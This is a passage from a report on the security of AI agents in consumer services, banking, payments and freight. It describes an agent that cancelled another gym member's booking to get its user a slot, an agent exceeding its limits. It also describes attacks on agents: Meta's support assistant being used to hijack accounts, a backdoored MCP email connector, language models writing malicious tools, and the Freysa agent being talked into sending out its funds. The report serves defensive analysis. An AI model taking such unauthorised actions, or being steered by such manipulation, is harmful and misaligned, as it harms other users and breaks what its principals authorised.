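The agent described the cancellation as a test, but because the system was live, the test itself caused harm. The agent could have asked Andrew first, or tried the request on a second account of his own. The Australian Signals Directorate classifies this behaviour as specification gaming, in which a system achieves its stated objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user wanted. It advises people to review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when other users may be affected.

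The story rests largely on Andrew's account and his messages with the agent. He works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, and Information Age notes that many readers doubted him for that reason. The booking-software company told ABC that it did not discuss specific security matters, according to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System, Books Slot*. The Australian Signals Directorate issued advice in response to the case, but its notice cites ABC's report and does not independently confirm it. Still, the flaw is ordinary, and the agent would not have needed unusual skill to do what Andrew describes.

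It is also unclear whether anyone broke the law. IBTimes UK describes three offences in Australia's Criminal Code that cover accessing or changing data without authorisation, with penalties of up to ten years in prison. All three require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised, and Andrew had only asked whether he could move up.

People disagree about whether the agent or the booking system needs fixing more. Steinberger says the latest models from leading companies will usually refuse to do this sort of thing. That may be true, but a column in the security publication SC Media cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs. That means at most 16% of runs included one. These were deliberate stress tests, so the rate in ordinary use may be much lower, but it would still be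 too high for a gym to rely on the models to refuse.

Niusha Shafiabady, a computing professor at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the case was a "textbook alignment failure", but she saw fragile infrastructure as the greater risk. The gym can't control which models its members use, but it can ask its supplier to make the server check that whoever cancels a booking owns it. That would stop both careless agents and spiteful members from cancelling other people's bookings.

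### Meta's support assistant

Meta's support assistant was the company's own agent, unlike Andrew's, which came from outside and exploited a weak check. Meta had given the assistant a role in recovering users' accounts. Meta (2026) announced in March that the assistant would solve account problems "from start to finish". Meta planned for it to reset passwords, among other actions, and had begun offering it to some people in the United States and Canada who could not log in.

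The attack on Instagram followed that recovery process. According to Krebs on Security, a video released by the attackers shows them using a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to appear near the account owner's home town. They requested a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant, and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a code that let them set a new password.

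Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, confirms that the system did not properly check whether the address the person gave matched the one on the account. It sent the reset link to the new address when it should have rejected that address. The attackers could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message.

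The first known attacks came well before the publicity. *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Meta's filing in Maine dates the incident to 17 April, and that Meta found the vulnerability on 31 May, more than six weeks later. The filing lists 20,225 affected accounts. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) treats this figure as a minimum. But in the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count of 37 users there an upper bound, because the real owners may have made some of the logins. If Meta counted the same way in Maine, the true total could be lower than 20,225.

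Accounts also differ on how much the attackers fooled the AI. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compares the attack to talking a customer-support employee into granting access. Willison (2026) thinks the attack barely counts as prompt injection, and blames Meta for letting a support bot complete an account takeover in one conversation. Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate part of the code.

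Meta has an interest in presenting the failure as an ordinary bug, but its explanation fits how simple the request was. A more suspicious model would not have solved the problem, because an owner who has lost access to an old mailbox makes the same request as a thief, in much the same words. The server has better evidence because it can compare the new address with the one on file.

A strict comparison also shuts out genuine owners who can no longer read mail at their old address. They would need some other proof of identity, and Krebs on Security quotes a security blog's claim that recovering a valuable Instagram account can take weeks. Meta was trying to speed up a process that was slow partly because it included identity checks.

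Meta disabled the assistant's recovery tool on the day it found the problem and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It says it will fix the address check before bringing the tool back, and is reviewing similar recovery processes on its other services.

### A connector that copied the mail

The software that connects an agent to an API can also be malicious. In September 2025, somebody published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on the package site npm and passed it off as the work of Postmark, a service that companies use to send email. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package, and that the impostor built trust over fifteen versions before adding a back door in version 1.0.16.

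The back door was a single line of code that sent a blind copy of each email to an address the developer controlled. Suppose a shop's agent uses the package to send a customer a password-reset link. The model gives the tool the customer's address and the text, and the tool adds the hidden recipient when it passes the message to Postmark's API. The model receives confirmation that the message went out, and the customer sees nothing odd. The extra recipient never appears in the model's input or output, so a defence against prompt injection would not detect it.

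Nothing obvious in the request would cause Postmark's server to reject it. The request carries the shop's own valid credential, and a company may copy its emails to anyone. Authentication and authorisation both succeed, even though the shop never intended to send the copy.

The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* puts the package's downloads at about 1,500 a week, which does not show how many companies lost email. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) says the package appeared on 15 September and turned malicious on the 17th, which leaves only two days for fifteen trustworthy versions. Either the package was older than that, or its reputation rested only on its version number.

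OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, dates from 26 September, nine days after the hostile release. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) advises anyone who used the package after mid-September to remove it, replace every credential sent through it and search their email logs for the hidden copies. Removing the package stops further copying but doesn't retrieve messages the developer has already received.

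A company could have protected itself by staying on a fixed version and reading the changes before accepting an update. The update added one line, so that review would have been quick. Reviewing updates is much harder for a company whose agents use dozens of connectors, each updated separately.

### Malicious tools for a few cents

Attackers can now have such tools written for them. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who uploads a hostile tool to a public directory and knows nothing about the agents or tasks of the people who might install it. The attack works only if a user installs the tool, an agent chooses it, and its code does the damage. *MalTool* examines the code, whereas earlier research concentrated on names and descriptions that attract users and agents.

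Researchers defined thirteen harmful behaviours, including sending files to the attacker, searching for stored credentials, deleting records and planting false entries in an agent's memory. They asked a language model to write tools that each carried out one of these behaviours. A separate program ran each tool to check that it did the intended harm and differed enough in structure from earlier ones. If a tool failed either check, the model received feedback and tried again. The tools had to vary because a scanner that recognises one malicious tool could also recognise its copies.

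The models produced working malicious tools despite their safety training. Each successful tool cost an average of about 1.3 cents with GPT-4o, 1.7 cents with GPT-5.2 and 3.3 cents with Claude Opus 4.6. Hu and colleagues built 1,300 standalone tools, 100 for each behaviour, which would have cost about $22 at the GPT-5.2 rate.

They also collected 10,573 real tools from three public directories and hid malicious functions in 5,727 of them. The altered tools still did their advertised jobs, much as postmark-mcp still sent email. They left the other 4,846 unaltered to measure how often scanners raise false alarms.

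When tested on this collection, six detection products missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones. The products included VirusTotal, a widely used malware-checking service, and three scanners designed for agents' tools. False alarms matter because the directories are large. One of them, mcp.so, lists more than 20,000 tools, so a scanner that wrongly flagged 5% would leave about 1,000 harmless tools for somebody to check.

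The study shows that hostile tools are easy to write and hard to detect, but it does not show how common they are or whether people would install them. The census in *Same Name, Different Server* found no hostile instructions in tools' descriptions, but a tool with an honest description can still contain hostile code. Scanners cannot inspect that code if the supplier runs the tool remotely and offers it only through an API.

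The damage such a tool could do depends on where it runs. According to Hu and colleagues, a tool on the user's computer normally receives the conversation only if the agent passes it along, but it inherits the agent's access to files. Those files often include the agent's memory and a plain text list of passwords and keys. A weather tool could then steal the credential for the company's payment system, even if the agent never used the two together.

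### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

A supplier that holds credentials for many customers is a more valuable target than any one of them. Drift, a product of the sales-software company Salesloft, provides chat assistants that talk to visitors on companies' websites. To pass on information from these chats, Drift needed access to the companies' customer records in systems such as Salesforce. Each company gave Drift a token, which let it connect without anyone typing a password.

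In August 2025, Google's threat researchers reported that attackers had stolen Drift's tokens and used them to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts between about 8 and 18 August. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attackers searched the exported records for passwords and cloud keys that could give access to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

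This was ordinary credential theft, but it shows the risk companies take on when they connect a supplier's agent to their records. The stolen tokens worked without the chat assistant, so nobody needed to trick it. A company could have been careful about everything its own assistant read and still lost data.

### Which safeguards would have helped

Server-side checks would have prevented the gym and Instagram cases, but they work less well when the request looks legitimate. Two other measures limit what a caller can do. One is to issue a credential that permits only certain actions and soon expires. The other is to have the agent act with the user's own rights, so that it can do only what that user could do, even if the organisation running it has more access.

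| Case | Server-side check | Narrow, short-lived credential | Acting with the user's own rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym waiting list | Stops it, by comparing the booking's owner with the caller | Stops it if the credential allows booking but not cancelling | No help if the server never checks what those rights are |
| Instagram accounts | Stops it, by comparing the address with the one on file | No help if the assistant may still send links to any address | Stops it, because a stranger has no rights over the account |
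| postmark-mcp | Stops it only with a list of approved recipients | Little help, because the tool needs permission to send email | No help, because the user may copy email to anyone |
| Salesloft Drift | Stops it if the tokens work only from Drift's own network | Reduces how much data the thieves can take and for how long | Little help, because the integration runs with no user present |

Short token lifetimes are hard to arrange because a chat integration must work all day without a person logging in. It usually holds a second token that it uses to get a new one when the first expires, so a thief who takes both can keep renewing. Narrow permissions are more dependable. If Drift's token had allowed it to add new sales contacts but not to export old support messages, the thieves would have found much less. The same reasoning applies to PocketOS, where a token for managing web domains could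 also delete a database.

Limits on recipients would suit some uses of email better than others. A company that sends reports only to its own staff can approve a single domain and have the mail service reject mail to any other address, including blind copies. A shop that writes to new customers every day cannot list them in advance, but it could still forbid blind copies, which few order confirmations need. Blocking the tool from the rest of the internet would not have helped, because the stolen copies left through Postmark itself.

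Limiting an agent to the user's own rights is simplest when the user is logged in. Account recovery is harder to give to an agent because someone who is locked out has not yet proved any rights over the account. Under the rule that David C passes on, the assistant should have only the powers of the person it is talking to. It could explain the process and send a link to the address on file, but it could not change that address until the person proved their identity.

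SC Media's column suggests a finer division, in which the server distinguishes between the customer, the application and the particular agent. The server could then always allow a type of action, allow it with approval, or block it. For example, a gym could let members' agents book classes but ask the member to confirm every cancellation.

That works only if agents identify themselves. An agent that uses its owner's ordinary login looks to the server like the owner, and the owner has little reason to disclose the agent if that means more confirmations. A gym that wants to give agents fewer powers than members would therefore have to detect undeclared agents, but it can check who owns a booking without knowing whether a person or an agent sent the request.

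## What is exposed in finance?

Bank customers use third-party agents to manage their accounts, and banks run internal agents for work such as payments and fraud detection. A bank decides what its internal agents can access, but a customer's agent may log in with the customer's password and be able to do whatever the customer can.

### Agents in customer accounts

On 22 October 2026, Axios reported that large US banks were finding AI agents they had not approved inside customers' accounts. According to Mother Jones, the customer had typically given an AI assistant permission and login details, although most banks require people to log in themselves. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site that summarised the Axios report, adds that some agents contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions.

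These claims come from unnamed sources. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that a Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Axios's sources say Morgan Stanley has begun blocking third-party agents. Both statements could be true, since a bank can block agents as a precaution and may not call a customer's own assistant rogue.

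Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money through AI agents' access to their accounts. It cites a banking source who told Reuters that banks usually spot and block transactions by agents using customers' logins. The source cautioned against calling such activity unauthorised when the customer has shared the login voluntarily.

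Banks' concern grew after Meta launched Muse, a personal AI assistant, in September. Muse can connect to a customer's bank through Plaid, a service that shares financial data between companies, and analyse their spending. Some customers give Plaid their bank password, while others approve the connection on the bank's own website. Approval through the bank is safer because the bank can issue a credential that only allows data to be read, whereas a password usually gives full access to the account.

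### Why a bank cannot tell whose wishes an agent is following

An agent that logs in with a customer's password leaves no audit trail of its own, as National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) explains. Banks can look for unusual behaviour, but their fraud models were trained on years of data from human customers. Faulkner (2026), in a commentary for the trade publication Digital Transactions, warns that these models can block an honest customer's agent or approve a thief's.

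Some agents are recognisable. Charles Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, gets a daily report of the agents his brokerage has blocked and told reporters that "it's not many", according to Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report claims unvetted AI agents*. IBTimes UK quotes him as putting the weekly number in the "tens and twenties". National Law Review reports 10 to 20 a week, and PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports dozens. These figures include only the agents that Schwab caught.

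Even if a bank knows that software is acting, it must work out whether the customer wanted the action. Suppose a customer tells an assistant to keep a month's rent in her checking account and put the rest somewhere better. Her bank sees a login and a $4,000 transfer to an account she has never used. It would see much the same if a web page had hijacked the assistant and the new account belonged to a thief. The instruction that distinguishes the two cases is in the assistant's chat history, which the bank does not have.

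Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy to tell companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. This would help banks recognise agents that declare themselves. It would not show whether an agent was doing what its user asked, and a thief's agent might not declare itself.

### Blocks and read-only access

Most of the large institutions separate reading an account from moving money out of it. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) summarises Financial Times reporting that Citigroup and Bank of America had joined JPMorgan Chase in restricting agents. The table combines these restrictions with the other positions banks announced in October and November.

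| Institution | Position on outside agents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | May not log in with customers' credentials | Reading data through services such as Plaid |
| Citigroup | May not log in or make transactions | Limited reading through certain approved providers |
| Bank of America | Restricted while the bank settles who is liable for their payments | Reading balances through authorised connections |
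| Charles Schwab | Blocked if unauthorised, including Muse | Planned connections for balances and research |
| Wells Fargo | No outright block | Use at the customer's own risk |

PNC is also moving to bar third-party AI agents from making transactions on customer accounts, under terms that take effect on 19 December, according to WPXI's *PNC moves to bar third-party AI agents from transacting on customer accounts* (2026).

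With read-only access, a hijacked agent cannot use the connection to make a transfer. But the agent may have other tools, and a bank statement can contain text from strangers, because anyone who sends a small payment can often write a reference that appears beside it. A hostile sender could use the reference to instruct the agent to email them the customer's balances. An agent that can send email would have all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

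AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark for prompt injection, includes banking tasks in which an agent handles jobs such as paying a bill, while the bill or the description of an incoming payment contains an attacker's instructions. AgentDojo scores the user's task and the attacker's task separately, which suits banking because an agent can pay the right bill and then send a second payment to a thief. A good score on its older, fixed attacks may overstate an agent's security, because models may have memorised those attacks and real attackers can write new ones.

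### The customers' case for access

Many people would benefit from an agent that could move their money. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, while other accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%. On $10,000, that is $10 a year compared with at least $330. People could make the transfer themselves, but they would have to keep comparing rates and moving money back when bills came due.

David Sacks, a technology investor, argues that banks should support agents directed by their users. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) quotes him as saying that most of the activity Axios described was customers sharing their logins, not a cyberattack. He points to American Express, which lets Muse users grant, limit and revoke access through an authorised connection. But Sacks also calls read-only access a sensible interim step, and treats full access with the user's password as a separate category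 of risk. He therefore disagrees with the banks mostly about what they should do next.

It is unclear how many customers want this. PYMNTS found that 37% of "AI power users" already rely mainly on AI to manage their finances, but they are unusual by definition. Forrester analyst Sucharita Kodali says most people don't know what agents are, let alone use them, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*.

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Apollo's chief economist calculated that paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. Danny Lohrfink, cofounder of Wealth.com, points out in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access* that a read-only agent can show a customer that her money would earn more elsewhere, but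 she still has to move it, and many customers never will. He also opposes letting AI make transfers unsupervised, because "there's really no undo button on a wire transfer."

The security problem is real despite the commercial motive, but that motive gives customers a reason to ask for a level of access between read-only and full control. For example, a bank could let an agent move money only between accounts it has verified as the customer's own. The customer would get most of the extra interest, and a thief who hijacked the agent could not send the money to himself.

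### Who pays when a customer's agent goes wrong

Several banks have rewritten their terms to make customers liable for what their AI agents do. Under JPMorgan Chase's new agreement, a customer who gives an agent access to an account authorises everything it does there, and the bank will treat the agent's instructions as the customer's own. National Law Review gives the agreement's effective date as 1 January 2027, but Realtid and More give 27 October 2026 in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called the change "a liability transfer".

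Wells Fargo's terms, effective from 24 November, make customers responsible even when an agent exceeds its instructions. Customers must withdraw the agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did and show it if the bank asks. They remain liable until the bank hears from them. A Wells Fargo spokesperson explained that customers can grant and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank may not see it.

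The rule assumes that an agent stops when its user tells it to. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asks what happens if a customer can prove she told the agent to stop but it carried on anyway. Changing the password would shut the agent out more reliably, provided the bank also ends any session the agent has open.

Realtid reports that Citi goes further and holds customers responsible if an AI tool leaks their login details or is hacked. These terms do not cover Citi's own AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Banks can enforce such terms only as far as the law allows, so a customer who has agreed to them may still have a claim.

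### Banks' own agents

All the major US banks use agents in their own operations, including wealth management and payments, according to a November 2026 Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times. Several large and mid-sized banks have tightened their controls on these agents since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Reuters' sources said that no bank had been affected by such incidents. Their statement covers only agents that escape their limits, so it doesn't show how often banks' agents make ordinary mistakes with customers' money.

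The new controls limit how much harm an agent can do before somebody stops it. Banks are narrowing agents' credentials, separating agents from critical systems, and limiting how long an agent can run and how much work it can do. An agent that misreads a payment file could make thousands of wrong entries overnight, but far fewer if its session ends after twenty minutes. A time limit helps less against a single large transfer, which takes seconds.

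Banks are keeping passwords and activity records out of agents' reach. Moving passwords elsewhere guards against what happened at PocketOS, where the agent found a stray token, and keeping records separate prevents an agent from altering the evidence of what it did. One source told Reuters that banks' logs also need to show whether a person approved an agent's actions. Banks are also working out how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials, because the log would otherwise attribute the agent's actions to the employee.

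Four sources described plans for "kill switches", which disconnect a faulty agent from other systems. A bank must also find any processes the agent has started, since these might keep running. A bank that switches off its fraud-detection agent still has to screen payments, so banks are testing backup arrangements for that work, as well as for loan processing and financial-crime reviews.

These are sensible precautions, and most would work against both a hijacked agent and one that makes a mistake on its own. But the sources are anonymous, several details come from only one of them, and Reuters gives no test results. Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist and former official at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says agents can behave after deployment in ways that testing did not reveal. A bank would therefore need to keep testing the limits it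 places on an agent after deployment.

### How an agent pays

Card payments rest on the assumption that whoever presents the card is the cardholder or someone the cardholder gave it to. *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that none of the usual checks allows for software that follows an absent cardholder's instructions. Payment companies are now writing protocols for this case.

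Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) with the cryptocurrency company Coinbase in late 2025. AP2 uses digital signatures, which let anyone check that the holder of a particular secret key approved a message and that nobody has changed it since. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two linked, signed documents, a Checkout Mandate for what the customer is buying and a Payment Mandate for the payment. Articles about the earlier version refer to Intent and Cart Mandates instead.

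Suppose a customer asks her assistant to buy a winter jacket, and she is there to approve the purchase. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* describes the later steps in detail:

1. The shop offers a checkout with the jacket and the final price.
2. The customer approves the purchase with her signature.
3. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the company that holds her payment details and, where there is one, to the card network. If their checks succeed, the agent receives a payment credential.
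4. The agent gives the shop this credential and the Checkout Mandate. The shop confirms that the checkout is the one it created, then starts the payment.
5. The customer's side and the shop's side each have receipts for the checkout and the payment, which they can use in a dispute.

If the customer wants the agent to buy while she is asleep, she signs limits in advance, such as two named shops, one jacket and no more than $120. She can't review a final basket, so her signature covers these limits, and the agent chooses a purchase that meets them. According to PayPal, the Payment Mandate also shows the card issuer that an agent is involved and whether the customer was present. The issuer can then treat the transaction differently from one she made herself.

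Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, focuses on identifying the agent. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* describe how the agent signs its request to the shop, which checks the signature with the agent's public key. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the shop or its infrastructure provider checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents. The request also includes the agent's intention to look at or buy a product, and data for recognising the customer.

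OpenAI and Stripe released their Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. In Stripe's version of the payment step, the shop receives a token that works only for that shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time, so a thief who stole it could not use it to shop elsewhere. All three designs let customers avoid giving the agent a bank password, which makes them much safer than the logins that banks are blocking.

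### What a signature leaves unproved

A valid signature from the customer's key shows that someone with access to the key approved a particular document. If that document contains limits, the shop and the payment companies can check a purchase against them without trusting the agent. If an agent hijacked by malicious text tried to buy a $900 gift card outside those limits, the purchase would fail.

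The agent can still make a bad purchase within the limits. Suppose a dishonest seller at one of the two approved shops hides an instruction in a listing that makes the agent pick the seller's flimsy $118 jacket over a good one at $80. Every signature is valid and the price is under the $120 limit. The customer wanted the best jacket, but "best" is hard to write as a condition that a payment network can check.

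AP2 is advertised as answering agent errors and hallucinations with "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent from the user". That claim is strongest when the customer signs the final checkout herself. When she signs limits in advance, the proof shows only that she accepted a range of purchases, and the agent can still make errors anywhere within that range. Tighter limits leave less room for error but also leave the agent less to do, because a customer who names the exact jacket, shop and price has already done most of the shopping.

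Visa says its signature check ensures that a request is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. The check shows that the request came from the holder of an approved agent's key, which makes the registry good protection against impostors. But an approved agent hijacked by a hostile web page still holds its key and signs requests as before, so the registry is weak protection against hijacking.

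Signed records help people settle disputes without fixing in advance who is liable. If the agent spent $150 under a $120 mandate, the customer can show that the purchase broke her limits, and whoever should have checked them has to explain why it went through. If it bought the $118 jacket, the shop can show that it delivered what the mandate allowed. The customer might then blame the company behind the assistant, but she would need the assistant's action log, because a payment mandate does not record what the assistant read or why it chose that listing.

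Bank of America is restricting agents until it has protocols for deciding who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorises. It also wants a person to approve money leaving an account. This would return the jacket purchase to the safer case, where the customer signs what she can see, but it would not help much if the agent described the flimsy jacket as the best available.

A more cautious arrangement is to give an agent a separate account. Robinhood, a stockbroking app, offers agentic accounts that isolate funds, set limits and include a kill switch, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Robinhood's customers still bear the risk, but they can decide beforehand how much they are willing to lose.

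### Agents that hold cryptocurrency

Keeping an agent's money separate from other funds is particularly important for cryptocurrency because no bank stands between the agent and the recipient, and nobody can normally reverse a transfer. The best-known early case, Freysa, was a game. In November 2024, its creators gave an agent control of a cryptocurrency wallet and told it never to release the money. Players paid a fee for each message to the agent, and most of the fees went into the prize. After 481 failed messages, a player convinced the agent that its function for sending money was for receiving it, and the agent transferred about $47,000 to the player.

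Freysa shows what can happen when an instruction is a wallet's only protection and attackers can keep trying. It is not evidence of how often criminals rob agents, because the players knew the rules and chose to pay. A limit in the wallet's code would have applied regardless of how the agent interpreted its functions, although it would also have made the game impossible to win.

In March 2025, AIXBT, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency markets, lost 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. An intruder broke into the dashboard its operators used to control it and queued instructions that made it send the money away. Instructions from the dashboard carried the operators' authority, so the intruder did not need to trick the model, and better resistance to prompt injection would probably have made no difference. A daily limit on transfers, or a second person's approval for large ones, could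 have saved most of the money.

### What regulators have said, and whether it binds

On 17 April 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve replaced their guidance to US banks on managing model risk. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) quotes the new text, which excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

On 4 November, the OCC issued a framework for examining banks' use of AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes the framework as the first AI-specific one from a federal bank regulator. The OCC wrote it for its examiners and created no new enforceable standards. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says the OCC does not expect banks to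 assess themselves against it.

The OCC judges risk mainly by what a system can do, so a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. In *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), Greenberg Traurig expects examiners to look more closely at payment agents and at systems that release payments held for suspected fraud.

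National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026) sets out what examiners may look for. An agent can do harm while technically running normally, so the OCC suggests rate limits, restricted permissions and ways to suspend the agent. The OCC also distinguishes a person who approves each action from one who watches an agent and can intervene. Either person needs enough information, expertise and authority to refuse, and the OCC warns that clicking a button may not amount to real oversight.

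The framework is not binding, so a bank cannot break it as it could break a regulation, but other laws and rules still apply. A bank that gives a customer false information about a fee has the same legal duties whether an employee or an agent made the mistake. Examiners can also raise concerns under existing rules on operational risk, cybersecurity and suppliers, so a bank would be unwise to ignore the questions its examiner is likely to ask.

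The framework covers banks' own use of AI and does little to settle what customers' agents may do. That depends more on an October 2024 rule from another regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which required banks to share account data, free of charge, with third parties their customers had authorised. Banking groups sued, a federal court stopped enforcement, and the first deadline, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. The bureau sent a proposed revision to the White House for review in August. The bureau has yet to decide who can act as a customer's representative and whether banks may charge for access.

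Executives have also spoken to the Federal Reserve about transactions made by agents, but it declined to comment publicly. The Paypers reports that regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, and that officials think the law may need to be clearer about how customers authorise autonomous systems and who is liable when those systems fail. For now, the most specific rules about customers' agents are in banks' own contracts.

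## What is exposed in logistics?

Banks can refuse to deal with a customer's agent, but freight companies routinely have to act on messages from strangers. A shipper has goods to move, a carrier runs the trucks, and a broker often matches the two. Many matches happen on load boards, websites where companies advertise freight and carriers bid to haul it. The parties may never have worked together, so they know each other mainly by email address, phone number and paperwork.

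### What freight agents do now

C.H. Robinson, a major US freight broker, makes the largest claims. C.H. Robinson (2026) says it has hundreds of connected agents, which quote prices in 32 seconds, process orders in 90 seconds, and schedule appointments across 42,000 locations. The agents also help to find carriers, track freight and handle invoices. In an earlier announcement, the company said its agents had performed more than three million shipping tasks.

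Other companies describe narrower uses. The tracking company project44 (2026) says its agents handled more than one million communications in 2025, or roughly one for every 1,500 of the 1.5 billion shipments it says it connects each year. Transport Topics (2026) reports that DHL Supply Chain uses agents from the startup HappyRobot for routine calls and emails, including follow-up calls to drivers. McKinsey's *Code and cargo* mentions an unnamed transport company whose 50 agents automated 60% of its check calls, which update a shipment's status.

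Independent evidence is thinner and suggests that most of the industry is well behind. BCG's *AI expectations rise in logistics scaled adoption remains limited* (2026) reports a January survey in which about 40% of logistics providers had moved beyond pilots, but only about one in ten had scaled AI across their core operations. The survey included 84 people at logistics providers, according to BCG's *AI Is Already Moving the Logistics Industry Forward* (2026), so one in ten is about eight respondents. In a Trimble survey covered by Truck News' *Survey*, 24% of carriers and logistics providers had no AI in their transport management software, and 39% had only basic AI.

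Both surveys asked about AI in general, and agents that act on their own are presumably rarer. Ben Wilkens, a security engineer at the US trucking association NMFTA, wrote in April that agents were "beginning to see adoption" in trucking. *AI Security Risks for Trucking Fleets* (Wilkens, 2026) mentions agents that match loads automatically and others with API access to load boards and fuel cards.

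### Which messages could move a truck

Thieves already deceive people through most of freight's ordinary channels. The table lists what an outsider can put into each channel. The last column is an inference about what could happen if an agent with the necessary tools read the message.

| Channel | What an outsider can supply | Possible action |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | A false booking, delivery address or bank account | Assign a carrier, change a destination, pay |
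| Phone calls | A request from someone posing as a customer or carrier | Change a destination, release a shipment |
| Load boards | Fake loads, or bids in a stolen name | Assign a carrier |
| Invoices | A false charge or altered bank details | Pay |
| Delivery documents | Altered shipping papers or false proof of delivery | Release a shipment, pay |

An agent with all five channels and all four actions would have up to twenty paths, counted the same way as for the refund agent. Companies can reduce this number by dividing the work among several agents. Wilkens advises that a route-planning agent should have no access to payroll, and a maintenance agent should have no access to load boards. But agents working on the same shipment may still pass information to each other. In an example from S&P Global (2025), an agent receives previously unavailable data and updates a logistics platform, which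 then uses the data to predict arrival times. A false update from a caller could reach the platform the same way.

Payment duties should be divided in a similar way. CCJ's *Combatting freight fraud in the spot market* advises that whoever arranges a carrier should not also approve changes to its bank details, and that two people should confirm any such change. Replacing both people with copies of one model would weaken this check, because the same message may fool both copies.

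A freight agent can also help a thief just by answering questions. The Trucker's *Organized crime drives surge in high-value cargo theft* describes groups that collect the name of the carrier assigned to a load and the names and contact details of staff. They then impersonate one of the companies and send the driver to a false address. An agent that answers status queries could reveal these details to a convincing caller, even if it could not change the shipment. Such an agent needs to verify who is asking before it discloses anything.

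### The theft of a shipment bound for Walmart

On 21 April 2026, workers at a warehouse in Lynn, Massachusetts, loaded about $1.7 million worth of condoms and lubricants onto trucks. The goods belonged to Global Protection Corp. and were going to a Pennsylvania company that fulfils orders for Walmart. Truck News' *$1.7M condom heist exposes growing cyber-enabled cargo theft risks* (2026) describes the theft, largely from the account of Ryan Findling, the manufacturer's director of operations.

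The thieves had first sent a small trucking company a phishing email disguised as a standard broker agreement, and the attached program gave them the company's credentials. They used these to bid for the shipment on the load board DAT and won it. The company says it never saw the booking because the thieves had filtered its email.

The thieves also posed as a broker to hire independent drivers, who arrived with the right shipment numbers and papers. Warehouse staff noticed that the trucks did not carry the expected company's name, but that is common for small carriers. Once the drivers were on the road, the thieves redirected them to a warehouse in the Bronx, where the drivers unloaded the goods and collected their pay.

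The theft helps show where an AI agent might fit, although nothing in the published account suggests that any of the companies had one handling the shipment or that the thieves used AI. The right-hand column of the table below is inference. For each step, it lists the human check that a company would hand over if it gave that step to an agent.

| Step in the theft | Human check an agent would replace (inference) |
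|---|---|
| A false broker agreement reaches the carrier | An employee decides whether the sender is genuine before opening the file |
| The thieves bid in the carrier's name | The broker's staff decide whether the bidder really is that carrier |
| The hired drivers arrive at the warehouse | Staff compare the truck, driver and papers with the booking |
| The thieves change the destination | A driver or dispatcher asks who authorised the new address |
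| The goods fail to arrive | Somebody calls to find out where the truck is |

An agent would not necessarily have done worse, since people missed the fraud at every step before the last. Software can also run tedious checks every time. Truck News' *AI demand — and tactics — drive surge in cargo theft* cites Keith Lewis, who runs operations at the cargo-theft database CargoNet, on a broker that lost nearly a dozen loads to a carrier whose own profile listed about six trucks. Lewis asks how such a carrier could pick up that many. A program could compare the number of loads with the number of trucks before every booking.

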